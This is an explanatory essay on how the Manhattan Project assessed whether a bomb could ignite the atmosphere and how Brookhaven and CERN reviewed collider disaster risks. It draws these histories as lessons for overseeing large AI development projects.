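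One government owned all of these vessels, so ownership can't explain why some of them were safer than others. The example is limited, though, because every case is public, which leaves open whether private operators would have done better or worse on average. SUBSAFE's task, keeping the sea out of a hull, is also well understood, whereas the engineer says nobody yet understands general-purpose AI well enough to predict its risks reliably.

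If an organization's habits matter more to safety than who owns it, someone has to check those habits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the IAEA, whose staff visit nuclear sites and review documents and procedures to assess their safety culture. Auditors could do the same at AI companies, and some researchers think this should be common practice. The method can be used whoever owns the site, but it might have less effect at government-owned sites, since an auditor can't order a government to fix problems as easily as a government can order a company to.

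Hastings-Woodhouse describes the safeguards a public project would need to build for itself. Congress would give its board, which would include technical experts, legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and a team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of catastrophe. She warns that a government project without enough caution could damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

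### Where the views part

Yudkowsky and Soares think officials would press ahead despite warnings. MacAskill and Brundage think a joint project would be worth having, mainly because it could slow down and its members would share power. Hadshar and the spacecraft engineer put more weight on how people run a project than on who owns it. These positions overlap but lead to different expectations on five points.

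1. *Whether a project honestly examines a catastrophic risk it has found.* Yudkowsky and Soares expect embarrassment and the promise of great benefits to win. Brundage expects openness to help, since leaders can't easily bury a calculation that scientists elsewhere are able to check. On the third view it depends on whether the people doing the calculation can publish an unwelcome answer. The relevant evidence is what happened when scientists on a public project asked whether their own work might destroy the world.

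2. *Whether warnings rise through a state hierarchy.* They can rise fast when somebody builds a channel for them. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, which cut the average journey of a critical report to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. But those reports were about foreign threats, and an official loses nothing by passing on news of somebody else's missiles. News that the government's own project is dangerous is harder to pass on. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have staff report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power and whenever a model showed a listed capability, so that raising a concern wouldn't always take courage. Dissenters could have someone else speak for them anonymously.

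3. *Whether many member states help or hinder.* Members may watch one another, or they may settle on whatever offends nobody, which Brundage calls a "lowest-common denominator" tendency. He also worries that a member with a secret AI project of its own could use its votes to delay the joint one. Deadlock isn't always bad for safety. If members can't agree to start a training run, nobody is in danger, but if they can't agree to repair a known fault, everybody may be.

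4. *Whether private developers do better.* Hadshar and her co-authors credit competition with some scrutiny of safety, and MacAskill has moved a little in their direction. Customers can punish faults they notice, such as an assistant that deletes their files. They can't easily punish a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Comparing public and private operators in the same industry would help to settle this, provided that the comparison covers rare disasters as well as everyday accidents.

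5. *Whether any of this carries over to AI.* Someone who accepts the alchemist argument will say that no organisation is careful enough, whoever owns it. Others can doubt the comparison because CERN's members aren't competing to own what it makes. Even a perfect record there would leave open how the same governments would behave if delay cost them money or military power.

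## The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the air

Three years before the United States tested the first atomic bomb, the physicists designing it asked whether the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world and kill everyone. They worked out the answer themselves, in secret and during a war, and went ahead with the test. Alex Zhao of OpenAI treats this as a case of scientists risking the world because they were in a race, while others treat it as a model of care. The disagreement is mostly about how sure the physicists were on the day of the test, which is hard to establish because the report that most accounts rely on dates from a year after it.

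### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met with a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley. A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. The group was considering a weapon that would use the heat of a fission bomb to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release far more energy. Edward Teller, one of the group, asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei can also react and release energy. If each reaction heated the surrounding nitrogen enough to make it react too, the process could spread through the whole atmosphere.

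*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, one of perhaps eight physicists in the group and later head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer called the danger of igniting the air "a terrible possibility" and took it to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes Oppenheimer going by train from Berkeley to see Compton, who drove him to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan. Compton remembered thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He also remembered the two men agreeing that they needed more experiments.

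Accounts differ on the date of this trip. Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969), a history from one of the American weapons laboratories, puts it in July 1942 and attributes it to the news that a fusion weapon might be possible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts it in July 1943 and says Oppenheimer came from Los Alamos. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since Bethe also remembered 1942, and Los Alamos did not open until the spring of 1943.

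While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe estimated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Both are positively charged, so they repel each other strongly, and he found a reaction "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back. According to Nautilus, Bethe said in 1982 that he would not have bothered to go to Michigan and that Teller's calculation contained unjustified assumptions.

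Teller later had Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, do the calculation more thoroughly. Some accounts mention an unpublished 1943 paper by the two men, numbered LA-001. The number is doubtful, because Los Alamos National Laboratory lists LA-1 as the notes from an introductory lecture course that Robert Serber taught there in April 1943. But the paper may well have existed, since Bethe remembered Konopinski writing "one or two very good papers" on the question.

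The clearest surviving account of the wartime result is in the project's official technical history, which David Hawkins wrote in 1947. He records that physicists studied the question carefully early in the project. They assumed that only the most energetic reactions would occur, and at the highest rate theory allowed. They found that even at about a hundred times the temperature a fusion weapon would need, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Hawkins concluded that science and common sense had ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

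The army set off the first bomb on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Shortly before, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant was the technical adviser to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project. He watched the test expecting a short flash. When the light went on for seconds, his first thought was that the reaction people had joked about a few minutes earlier had really happened.

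### The worry after the war

In October 1945, three months after the Trinity test, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a fusion bomb igniting the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions were "based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted the government to build the fusion bomb, so he had a motive for making it look safe by comparison. His comment about Trinity is still striking, because he had raised the question himself.

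In March 1946 Bethe published a short article on whether air or water could explode. That month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to him about a planned underwater test in the Pacific. Bridgman worked on high-pressure physics and admitted that he knew little about nuclei. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what would happen so far into new territory, and thought the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He worried most that the public would turn against science altogether if it learned that scientists had relied on a flimsy argument. The director of Los Alamos forwarded his views to Groves, but it is unclear whether they changed anything.

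Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished their report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), on 14 August 1946, after the United States had held the underwater test in July. Some accounts place the report before Trinity. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), an article on an American political website, says that Teller and Konopinski announced their findings six months before the test. This misdating makes the decision to go ahead with Trinity look better documented than it was. LA-602 is good evidence of how the physicists reasoned, but the assurance they had in July 1945 came from earlier work that survives mostly in other people's summaries.

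### How LA-602 compares gain with loss

The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated and compared both rates at a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of a quantity, their policy was "exaggerating the dangers".

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" begins with the reaction that would release the energy. The nuclei of oxygen and the other gases in air are more stable than those of nitrogen, so two nitrogen-14 nuclei were the most dangerous pair. They release the most energy if they merge completely into silicon, but this happens rarely, and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which don't heat the air nearby. More often the pair breaks up into other particles. The breakup that releases the most energy produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle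 (a helium nucleus), which share 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The report assumes that every reaction releases this maximum.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller next needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross-section, the size of target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross-section for two nitrogen nuclei, so they used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, and assumed that every hit caused a reaction. In the most pessimistic version, they applied this even to slow nuclei, which would nearly always bounce off each other. Another version used the physicist George Gamow's formula for the small chance that slow nuclei get through the electrical repulsion between them.

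The energy gain per nitrogen nucleus is then

½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV per second,

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross-section, *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over all pairs. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. With 2 barns throughout, this comes to about 420,000 × √*T* MeV per second, where *T* is the temperature in MeV. Physicists often give very high temperatures in this way, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

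They looked for other sources of energy. A bomb might raise clouds of steam from the ocean, whose hydrogen could react with nitrogen. Alpha particles, protons and neutrons from the main reaction might hit fresh nitrogen and cause more reactions. Experiments had shown that the cross section for neutrons and alpha particles reacting with nitrogen was no more than about an eighth of a barn, so those reactions could add little energy.

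The energy escapes through the electrons. At these temperatures air is a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons, and the fast nuclei gradually pass energy to the electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). The X-rays carry energy away through the air. At every temperature that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered, the air lost energy this way faster than the reactions could replace it.

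The calculation's "safety factor" was the ratio of energy loss to energy gain. It falls as the temperature rises, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV. At that point, the most pessimistic estimate of the gain was more than 60% of the estimated loss. That margin is uncomfortable when the risk is the end of the world, but it applies only at temperatures that no bomb came near.

| Temperature | In degrees | Where it comes up |
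|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 MeV | A few million | Air that a fission bomb has heated |
| 0.035 MeV | About 400 million | Wartime estimate for igniting deuterium |
| 3 MeV | About 35 billion | Loss exceeds gain 60 times in the wartime estimate |
| Just over 10 MeV | About 120 billion | Loss exceeds gain 1.6 times in LA-602 |

The wartime factor of 60 and the later 1.6 probably rest on different assumptions about how hot the electrons are. If they are as hot as the nuclei, they radiate strongly, and the standard formula for bremsstrahlung gives a margin of almost exactly 60 at 3 MeV. In LA-602 the electrons are much cooler than the nuclei, because they receive energy slowly and radiate it away. With the same 2-barn cross-section, this cuts the margin at 3 MeV to something like 2. Hawkins doesn't describe the wartime method, so this explanation is an inference from the numbers. If it is right,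 the physicists at Trinity thought they had a much wider margin at extreme temperatures than their later, more careful work supported.

Wiescher and Langanke point out that the real Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in, so X-rays might not escape a fire in the air. The hypothetical fire in LA-602 would have given off much more energetic X-rays, which pass through air more easily. The report also covers the case where the radiation is trapped, because at very high temperatures, radiation filling a space holds far more energy than the reactions could supply.

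A short calculation bears this out. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic metre of air reacted, the energy released would be about 6 × 10¹³ joules. The energy of trapped radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so this much energy corresponds to about 17 million degrees, roughly the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse with each other. This argument doesn't depend on the unmeasured cross-section.

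### How much bomb it would take

A bomb can be too small to ignite the air. Alpha particles carry most of the energy from the reaction, and if the hot region is small, they escape before sharing that energy with the nitrogen inside. LA-602 estimates that they travel about 57 metres, so the bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius to about 10 MeV.

The energy this takes is easy to recompute:

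1. A sphere with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres.
2. Air at ordinary density has about 5.4 × 10²⁵ nuclei in each cubic metre, so the sphere contains about 4.2 × 10³¹.
3. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV (three-halves of the temperature), or about 6.3 × 10³² MeV in total.
4. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it fissions.
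5. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.3 million kilograms, or 1,300 tonnes, of completely fissioned material.

The electrons would also take up energy, so the real requirement is higher. Trinity released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, from the fission of a little over one kilogram of plutonium. Even if all of that energy had gone into the nuclei of this sphere of air, it would have fallen short by a factor of about a million.

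Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in a way that might ignite it, because the rest goes into radiation. On that estimate, a bomb would have to fission 130,000 tonnes of material to risk igniting the air, about a hundred million times as much as Trinity did. A solid block of uranium that heavy would fill nearly 7,000 cubic metres, which fits their report's statement that a dangerous bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The report warns that a fusion bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because it puts less of its energy into radiation.

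Even a bomb of that size would probably not start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. As the fire grew, X-rays would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy. The report estimates that this loss would begin to quench the reaction after it had spread a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

The report ends less confidently than it begins. The three physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they left open a distant possibility of "some other less simple mode of burning". They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactivity. They wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

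### Where "three in a million" comes from

The well-known claim that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton said that he would not go ahead if the chance were more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure turned out to be "slightly less".

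In her article, three in a million was the highest chance Compton would accept, and the calculated chance was lower. Later writers blurred the distinction between the limit and the calculated chance. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller than three in a million. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure of three in a million in a 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which warned that a bomb might still set off the air or the sea.

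Bethe replied that this had never been true. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he added that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations, so the fear still haunted him.

There are other reasons to distrust the figure. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Buck's article is also hard to reconcile with itself, because if Compton would sooner have accepted Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind, he would hardly have agreed to a three-in-a-million chance of doing so.

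The figure of three in a million is not the result of the physicists' calculation. LA-602 compares two rates, and neither it nor Hawkins's account contains a probability of ignition. Turning a safety factor of 1.6 or 60 into a probability would have required an estimate of how likely each assumption was to be wrong, and by how much, and neither document contains one. Compton may have named a limit in conversation, or Buck may have misheard him.

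Bethe was right that the air cannot ignite, and by his own account he was completely certain of it in July 1945. But that doesn't quite settle how confident the physicists could justifiably have been at the time, because their reasoning might itself have been mistaken (argument error). Teller effectively admitted in his letter to Fermi that the chance of such an error was not zero, and nobody has ever calculated it.

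### Measurements and a second calculation

The further work that LA-602 recommended came a few years later. Wiescher and Langanke write that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. The measured value for nitrogen was below the 2 barns that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so their estimate had erred on the safe side. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data.

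There was reason to measure, because the bombs were growing. Trinity's million-fold shortfall did not apply to a weapon a thousand times more powerful. Testers were also starting to explode bombs under water, which is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. Wiescher and Langanke say that the fear persisted throughout the test program, but there is little sign that it slowed the testing.

Dudley's article led to further review in the 1970s. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, assured the government that ignition was "completely impossible", even with unrealistically powerful bombs. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two Livermore physicists, published a fuller analysis. They considered both the case in which radiation escapes and the one in which it stays as hot as the matter around it, and concluded that no explosion could ignite the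 atmosphere or the oceans.

Weaver and Wood also calculated that, for the oceans to burn, the water would need about 20 times as much deuterium as it has and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons. Any physicist could now challenge the argument, 34 years after Trinity.

### How well the project handled the risk

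*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay written partly in answer to the critics, praises some of the best physicists of their generation for taking a frightening idea seriously, doing the calculations and checking one another's work during a wartime race. The record largely supports this view. Teller's worry reached Oppenheimer at once and Compton soon afterwards, and nobody seems to have punished Teller for raising it. Bethe thought he deserved credit.

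It helped that Teller raised his concern in 1942, before the plants that would make the uranium and plutonium existed, because the physicists could check it without delaying the project. Schedule pressure became much stronger later. Hawkins writes that once there was enough material for a bomb, every month of delay counted as a loss to the war. A physicist who raised the same concern for the first time in July 1945 would have been asking Groves to call off the test, and might have been received differently.

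The case also does not show what the project would have done if the calculation had found a serious danger. The result favoured going ahead, so nobody had to choose between building the bomb and keeping the world safe. Compton later claimed that he would have stopped, but he led only one of the project's laboratories, and Groves took charge of the whole effort in September 1942. It is hard to know whether a physicist could have used such a calculation to persuade Groves to give up a weapon that Groves believed Germany was also building.

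The project was weakest on outside review. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this criticism most fully in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He credits the physicists with checking, but objects that secrecy kept everyone else from examining the result, so a calculation on which the world might depend got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper. The physicists also wanted the bomb to work, which made them prone to believe reassuring answers. And he doubts that a few scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone that they had checked thoroughly enough.

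The scientists at Los Alamos had opposed compartments like the ones Brundage suggests, and Groves let them talk freely inside the laboratory in return for stricter control of contact with the outside. But if Bethe's memory is right, Compton, who was Oppenheimer's superior when the question of igniting the air came up, never saw the calculations that answered it. Without that evidence, he could not have exercised much authority to stop the project.

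It is also unclear whether anyone told the country's political leaders. Conant knew, and he was close to Groves, but Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, reports in *The Doomsday Machine* that he found no evidence that the scientists raised it with the civilian authorities. Hitler did hear of a similar worry. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might run on without limit, and got no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star, though he also joked about it. Germany gave up on the bomb for other reasons, mainly because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time.

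### Castle Bravo and the chance of a mistake

Ord supports his criticism with a later mistake by the same laboratory. In March 1954 the United States tested a fusion bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 5 megatons (some accounts say 6), and it released about 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to react and assumed that the lithium-7 would do nothing. But the bomb's fast neutrons also broke the lithium-7 into useful fuel, and it contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion spread radioactivity over a much larger area than planned and caused an international incident.

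By 1954 the physicists knew far more about fusion than in 1945, and they had spent much longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere. Ord thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1% before Trinity. Since the laboratory later made such an error in a fairly similar calculation, he isn't sure the physicists managed the risk successfully.

But the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield as accurately as they could, so an overlooked reaction directly affected the result. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to find out whether ignition was possible even on the worst assumptions. An error of a factor of three would have made the yield prediction badly wrong, but it would have made no difference to Trinity, which fell short of heating the 57-metre sphere by a factor of at least a million.

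The reply is strong but incomplete, because the designers of Castle Bravo left out a whole process rather than getting a number slightly wrong, and it's harder to say how large a margin covers something nobody thought of. Wiescher and Langanke mention a reaction that LA-602 also left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. It was harmless as far as ignition goes, but by the 1960s it had nearly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. An omitted process could have been fatal only if it supplied far more energy than nitrogen fusion, at temperatures thousands of times lower than those at which the margin became thin. This is very hard to reconcile with what physicists already knew about nuclei in 1945.

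In 1942, the year Teller raised his question, the same physicists got nearly the same question badly wrong for another fuel. Bethe told Horgan that they thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, and later found it very difficult. This error made fusion look easier than it was, so it would have exaggerated the danger of igniting the air. But it shows that their theory of how fusion spreads was unreliable then, and that their confidence about nitrogen had to come from the size of the margin.

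Zhao's comparison with AI therefore gets the episode partly wrong, because the project's physicists did not seriously doubt that the world would survive the test. The better criticism is that they could check their reasoning only by reasoning further. They could at least calculate what ignition would require and how far short the bomb fell. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for losing control of an AI system.

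Ord proposes two things the project could have done without giving up secrecy. It could have appointed a red team to make the strongest case against going ahead, perhaps by arguing that the reaction might spread after all or that even a tiny remaining chance was too much. It could also have had a separate team of nuclear physicists analyse the problem from the beginning, to see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons. Both would have taken people away from the bomb when the war had already absorbed most of the country's physicists.

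The history of the bomb is good evidence that a separate team helps to catch mistakes. Ord recounts that American scientists assumed for two years that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle. In 1941 the British, who had been working separately, told them that it needed fast neutrons. The Americans in turn corrected a British mistake about graphite, a material for reactors. German scientists made a similar mistake about graphite and, with nobody to correct them, never found out.

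An international laboratory could draw on this advantage, since its members would bring scientists with different training and assumptions. But it could also lose the advantage by bringing them all together. The British sent their scientists to Los Alamos in 1943, where they contributed a great deal to the bomb. As a result, by the time of Trinity the people best able to check the Americans' work were colleagues working towards the same test.

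## CERN's review of whether its collider could destroy the Earth

Half a century after Trinity, particle physicists faced a question much like Teller's, but in peacetime and in public. A collider speeds up two beams of particles to nearly light speed and crashes them together. In 1999 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. CERN was preparing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons and lead nuclei at much higher energies. Some people feared that one of these collisions might destroy the Earth.

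Before starting their colliders, Brookhaven and CERN each asked physicists to review the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, found no reason to delay Brookhaven's collider. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), found no danger from CERN's. Both reviews were public, and outsiders soon found weaknesses in their reasoning.

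### What people feared

Black holes caused the most worry at CERN. A proton collision at the LHC releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, though in a far smaller space. If Einstein's theory of gravity holds at that scale, the pull between the particles is much too weak to make a black hole. But some theories give space extra dimensions that matter only at tiny distances, and in these theories gravity might be strong enough. Physicists would still expect the black hole to vanish almost at once, because Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should radiate their energy away. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) puts its likely lifetime at around 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation directly, and the fear was that the black hole would turn out to be stable, stay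 inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of strange matter, which would contain the heavier strange quark as well as the up and down quarks that make up protons and neutrons. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It would then be positive until it captured enough electrons to become negative again, and it could repeat this cycle until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues gave strangelets most of their attention because they knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it began. They thought it extremely unlikely to begin, since strange matter would have to be stable even in lumps small enough for a collision to make, and a collision would have to make a negatively charged one. A positive strangelet would be harmless because electrons would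 surround it and keep it apart from other nuclei.

Vacuum decay would destroy much more than the Earth. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If our vacuum isn't the state with the lowest energy, a strong enough disturbance might push a tiny region into a lower-energy state. That region would grow at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached.

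### Nature's own collisions

The main reassurance in all three cases is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's for billions of years. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts of energy to match an LHC proton collision, and a few have a thousand times more. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² in total since the planet formed. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors over the detector's lifetime. Ellis and colleagues therefore estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole program about a hundred thousand times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, which is a much bigger target.

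The argument works best against vacuum decay. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made it in 1983, when they considered the part of the universe from which a growing bubble would already have reached us. The Brookhaven reviewers' updated count was about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies in that region, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions that RHIC's physicists planned. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, but even for gold the reviewers put the chance that RHIC would trigger decay below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

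Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning in 2005. Even if such disasters were common, anyone left to ask about them would live on a planet that had escaped, so our own survival is weak evidence about the danger. Their corrected estimate took account of when planets form, since if disasters were frequent, most survivors would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. It put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg note in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that by 2005 RHIC had been running for five years with this flaw in its safety case.

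Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect comparison for black holes and strangelets because their products move faster than some of those made at a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, the products carry its momentum and travel at nearly the speed of light. At a collider, the momentum of the two head-on beams cancels, so a product can be almost at rest. If it moves at less than 11 kilometres a second, it can't escape the Earth's gravity. Stable black holes made by cosmic rays might therefore have passed harmlessly through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could settle inside and grow. A fast strangelet made on the Moon's surface might also do no harm, because it would probably break up against other nuclei before it slowed down.

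### The evidence from dense stars

Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN tried to close this gap for black holes. They considered the case in which Hawking was wrong and the LHC made black holes that never evaporated.

Most of these black holes would start with an electric charge because they would form from charged quarks, and charged objects steadily lose energy as they pass through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for particle masses). The Sun would stop ones much heavier than the LHC could produce at 14 TeV. If cosmic rays made dangerous charged black holes, huge numbers would have collected in the Sun by now.

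A neutral black hole is harder to rule out, because it would hit only about one particle on its way through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge but not evaporate, since both processes depend on similar quantum principles. They assumed it could happen anyway and looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole. A white dwarf, the remains of a star like the Sun, has roughly the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth. A neutron star is even denser, with a radius of about 10 kilometres.

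Any black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would eat a white dwarf much more quickly. The speed depends on the number of dimensions, and Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. For the case in which the extra dimensions are as large as the theory allows, they found the following:

| Dimensions of space and time | Least time for serious growth in the Earth | How long a dense star could last |
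|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Similar to five dimensions |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | About 80 million years (heavy white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so the theories in which the collider would endanger the Earth can't be right.

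Smaller extra dimensions would slow a black hole's growth in both the Earth and white dwarfs, which might have left a size at which white dwarfs survive and the Earth doesn't. To check this, Giddings and Mangano considered the distance at which gravity would change from its strong short-range form to its ordinary one. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs before they reached the ages we observe. The two ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which a black hole could destroy the Earth before the Sun dies and still be consistent with the white dwarfs we see.

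The evidence from neutron stars is weaker. Their magnetic fields turn away many cosmic rays, so the calculation relies on neutron stars that orbit another star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which could then enter the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field. These events would be too rare to support the argument if the most energetic cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, which astronomers couldn't rule out at the time. But the argument needs neutron stars only in cases where a black hole would take about 100 billion years to destroy the Earth.

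Ellis and colleagues used results from RHIC to assess the risk of strangelets. RHIC's collisions produced particles in the proportions expected at about 1.6 trillion degrees, while a strangelet would fall apart at some tens of billions. The review compared making a strangelet there to making an ice cube in a furnace, and judged it even less likely at the LHC. This is good evidence about the LHC, but Brookhaven couldn't have obtained it in 1999 without running the machine whose safety was in question.

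### Who the reviewers were

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether Brookhaven's RHIC collider might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he also mentioned strangelets, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". His reply was meant to calm people, but it started the alarm. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law article, his comments brought a surge of questions from the media.

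John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, then asked four physicists to gather the arguments into one report. They were Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. None worked for Brookhaven, but the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, paid for research by all four. Wilczek had also already publicly dismissed the danger he was reviewing.

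Another team, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, made a separate assessment and also found RHIC safe. De Rujula led a panel at CERN, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, so this team had a reason to find fault. Reassurance from a rival is usually stronger evidence than reassurance from a colleague, but CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions too, so a finding that they were dangerous would also have hurt CERN.

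CERN's management commissioned two reviews of the LHC. The first, in 2003, came from what John Ellis and colleagues describe as a panel of independent experts. The 2008 update came mostly from CERN's own staff. Ellis, Gian Giudice, Mangano and Urs Wiedemann worked in its theory division, and the only outsider was Igor Tkachev, of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. Mangano was helping to review a case that relied heavily on his own paper with Giddings. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, whose members mostly work at other institutes, then endorsed the report.

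The reasons for dismissing the danger from black holes had changed by then. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers thought that gravity in any foreseeable collider would be far too weak to make one. By 2001 other physicists were suggesting that the LHC might make them, and the 2003 panel relied on the argument that they would evaporate through Hawking radiation. Then a few theorists questioned whether Hawking radiation always happens, and CERN turned to the argument that dense stars have survived bombardment by cosmic rays. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) presents this as experimenters replacing their arguments as physics undermined them.

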